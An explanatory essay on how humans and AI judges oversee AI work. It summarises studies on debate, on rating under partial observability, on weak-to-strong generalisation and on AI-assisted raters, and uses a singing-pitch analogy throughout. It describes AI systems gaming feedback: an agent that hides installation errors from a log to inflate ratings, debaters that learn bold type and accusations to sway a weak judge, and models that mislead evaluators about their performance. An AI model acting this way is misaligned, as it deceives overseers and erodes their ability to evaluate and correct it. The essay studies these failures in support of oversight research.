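Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.6% afterwards. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards.

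The first group started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, this group probably had about 92 people, in which case chance alone could explain the difference from 50%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, but that drop was not statistically significant.

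*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers some evidence on when a critic helps a weaker judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges checked less after reading the criticism and took the critic's word instead. There were only five pairings, and the strongest were the ones that improved, so the result could simply mean that more capable models gain more from debate.

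Weaker judges may need longer debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened AI judge that read an extra rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a stronger judge that hadn't. But the debaters learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations, and the weak judge was easily swayed. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found a similar weakness in people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). When they added rhetorical tricks to one side of a debate about a detective story, the verdicts of 369 readers shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

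### A pitch trace for a judge who can't hear pitch

A pitch trace could do for Tom what a revealed pixel does for the judge in the picture game. It is a graph of the voice's frequency over time, which software can draw from the recording. Musicians measure the distance from the intended note in cents, or hundredths of a semitone:

distance in cents = 1200 × log₂(frequency sung / frequency intended)

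If the melody calls for the A at 440 hertz and the voice sings 430, the formula gives about −40, so the note is 40 cents flat. Tom can read this from the graph as easily as Ruth can.

Suppose one debater tells Tom that the voice is flat in the second line, and the other says it is only vibrato, a regular wobble in pitch. The first replies that vibrato would swing above and below the intended note, whereas this voice stays below it for two full seconds. Tom can decide who is right by checking those two seconds on the graph, without studying the whole song. The graph must come from software that neither debater controls.

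The second debater might then argue that the singer bent the note on purpose, as blues singers do. Tom can check whether the user asked for blues, and whether the voice bends other notes the same way. But if the debater says that the flat note doesn't spoil the song, Tom can't use the graph to check, because the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it matters. The singing teachers in Michael and Gilman's experiment gave some of their highest marks for intonation to a singer with one note 60 cents flat.

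A debater could also tell Tom that 70% of the people who hear the flat notes prefer clip A. He could confirm this from the votes, and it might be all a developer needs from him. But he would only know what other people prefer. He still wouldn't know how the flat notes sound, so he would have no basis of his own for siding with Ruth or with Inés. The debaters also couldn't settle the question by dividing the song into smaller parts, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, because a song can be dull even if nobody objects to any single bar.

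### Systems that learn to look good

If Tom votes without a pitch trace, training on his votes does not reward a generator for singing in tune. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem mathematically. It assumes that a rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and votes according to that belief.

In one example, an AI agent has to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case any error appears in the log, install it with an added command that hides errors, or skip the installation. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

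The values below are invented for illustration. A successful installation earns 10 points, a visible failure loses 5, and a hidden failure loses 8 because it is harder to repair. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the installation failed.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
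| Installs CUDA with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 |

A hidden failure does 8 points of damage, but the rater thinks there is only a 25% chance of one and so expects a loss of 2. Hiding errors therefore looks best to the rater, and training on the rater's votes will make it more common. With these values, visible errors would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

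Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system gets better ratings by making raters overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a system wastes effort proving that it did well. In their example, a PhD student spends an entire meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

When the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, it provably involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The difference between how good a system looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The system trained on the rater's votes looks better than the ideal system but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. Either the overestimates have grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimates have shrunk at the expense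 of real performance, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) on answering questions and writing programs. When people lacked the time or skill to evaluate the work properly, language models misled them into thinking the models performed better than they did.

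### Working out what the rater believed

A developer who knows what a rater believed can take that belief into account when interpreting the rater's vote. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training would reward the robot for putting its hand there. A developer who knew about the mistake could reward grasping instead.

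The model describes each piece of work by its features. For each feature, it multiplies the amount the rater believes is present by how much the rater values that feature, and the rater's score is the sum of these products. To find how good the work is by the rater's own standards, the developer keeps the rater's values but replaces the believed amounts with the true ones.

Suppose Tom scores three equally loud clips. He notices a voice that is a full semitone flat, but not one that is off by 0.4 of a semitone.

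| Clip | Semitones flat | Semitones flat, as Tom hears it | Tom's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In tune | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Very flat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clip B | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

Tom's score for the in-tune clip shows that he gives this loudness 2 points, and his score for the very flat clip shows that he takes off 3 points for a semitone of mistuning. Clip B's corrected score is therefore 2 − 3 × 0.4, or 0.8. If he had never heard the very flat clip, his scores would fit any value for mistuning, including a positive one. Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. If a reviewer never notices a security flaw, the reviewer's scores are compatible with a preference for insecure code. The problem disappears if the reviewer recognises a flaw in at least one other piece of code.

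This is a mathematical version of the good critic's argument in Hume's essay, and it relies on the same doubtful assumption that if large faults are unwelcome, small ones are too. It is more useful for code than for songs, because a security flaw can harm a reviewer who never notices it.

The developer also has to know what each rater believes. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the learning algorithm had an exact model of the rater's beliefs and found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had not, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because some outcomes produced identical logs, so it was impossible to infer from the rater's votes how they would value each outcome separately. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate real raters' beliefs, but their paper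 is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### Whether a model can outgrow its raters' errors

Another hope is that a capable model will learn what its raters meant and ignore their mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

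(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

If a teacher is right 70% of the time and a student would reach 95% with correct labels, the gap between them is 25 percentage points. A student that reaches 90% after learning from the teacher's labels has recovered 20 of those points, or 80% of the gap.

Whether this can work for human raters depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose two groups of raters each label thousands of clips as in tune or out of tune, and 70% of each group's labels are right. The first group's errors are random, while everyone in the second group judges by loudness, which happens to give the right answer for 70% of the clips.

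| Raters' errors | Labels that match the true tuning | Labels that match loudness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 58% |
| All from following loudness | 70% | 100% |

If the teachers' errors are random, the true tuning predicts their labels better than loudness does, so a student that learns to detect tuning will fit the labels best and can become far more accurate than its teachers. But if the teachers all judge tuning by loudness, a student that learns loudness will match every label and be no more accurate than they are. It could correct this error only if something besides the labels favoured tuning, such as earlier training on music theory or a set of clips with known answers.

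Calculating the gap recovered also requires correct answers, so a researcher can do it for clips with known pitch but not for work that nobody can mark. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to any plan that trains AI on easy tasks and trusts it to do well on hard ones. The paper also notes that AI agents have begun doing research aimed at raising this score, so any flaw in the score will affect all the research they produce.

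### AI help for raters

An AI assistant could also help the rater directly, for instance by pointing out possible faults. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although some critiques described flaws that did not exist.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists several open questions about assisting raters in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, including whether raters tend to ignore a good assistant or follow it uncritically. AISI recommends work by Bridgers and colleagues (2024) on assisting raters and on combining human and AI ratings.

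How much a rater should rely on an assistant depends on how accurate the rater is alone. Suppose software that detects flat singing is right 90% of the time. Tom, who is guessing, would go from 50% to 90% accuracy by always following it. Ruth is right 95% of the time on her own, so always following it would lower her accuracy to 90%. She can still use it to decide which clips to check again. If their errors are independent, Ruth and the software will agree on 86% of clips and be right on 99.4% of those. On the other 14%, Ruth is right only about two thirds of the time, so a developer could send those clips to a third judge.

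However, Tom's new accuracy comes entirely from the software. If he just copies its answers, his vote adds nothing. He contributes only when he can check them, for example by comparing the pitch trace with the melody and noticing that the software has used the wrong key.

### When there is no true quality to find

AISI's agenda assumes that each piece of work has a quality that someone could know in theory, even if it isn't obvious at first. This is reasonable for many of the tasks AISI has in mind, such as writing code that has to run, and for judging whether a voice is flat. But it fails when Ruth and Inés hear the same flat notes and disagree about which song is better, unless the developer has first chosen one of the three targets for a rating, such as what the audience enjoys.

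Some of AISI's proposals would then not work as intended. For example, it asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters. This should make the result more accurate if a question has a right answer and people know when they are guessing. On a question of taste, it would give more influence to whoever feels most certain. It could go wrong even on a question of fact, because Tom may be very sure that the louder clip is better sung.

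In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who are connected with AISI, list "plural and contested values" and verification limited by expertise as separate obstacles to human supervision. In their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, they say that values vary between people and cultures and change over time. A better-informed judge would help with the limits on expertise but could leave a disagreement about values unresolved.

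### Where the comparison with hearing fails

Advanced AI work often has flaws that matter whether or not anyone likes the result. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They worry that the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive. People would train the agents by approving or rejecting their research, but reviewers can approve research that is wrong. Training would remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, much as a generator trained on Tom's votes could keep its flat notes.

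A developer can at least test Tom on recordings with known errors, and a similar test works for AI judges. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) considers a judge whose verdict stays the same after someone edits a picture to change the correct answer. The judge may be ignoring the picture or unable to perceive the edit. If it detects planted visual errors in the original picture more often than a judge without the picture could, it isn't simply ignoring the picture.

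Researchers can plant errors in a safety assessment too, but a reviewer who finds them may still miss the errors that AI systems make on their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these to be unlike human mistakes. They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or on research problems with known solutions. In such tests the expert has the role that Ruth has for Tom. The results would be useful, but they couldn't show how a method performs on work beyond every expert's ability, because nobody could check the answers.

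A supervisor of advanced AI can come to understand a proof she couldn't follow at first if it is explained patiently, and she can then check it herself, whereas no explanation will let Tom hear the flat note. But Tom has a reliable instrument to detect what he can't hear, and a supervisor may have none. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that no comparable test shows whether an experiment on today's models provides any evidence about the next one. They add that experts can disagree about this even after dividing it into smaller questions.

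Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do before anyone discovers them. A music company that releases an out-of-tune song will soon hear from customers who notice, and can correct it. Scientists have often corrected errors in a similar way, as when experiments led physicists to abandon the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process isn't safe for judging whether a powerful AI system can be trusted, because developers might discover the mistake only after the released system had done serious harm.
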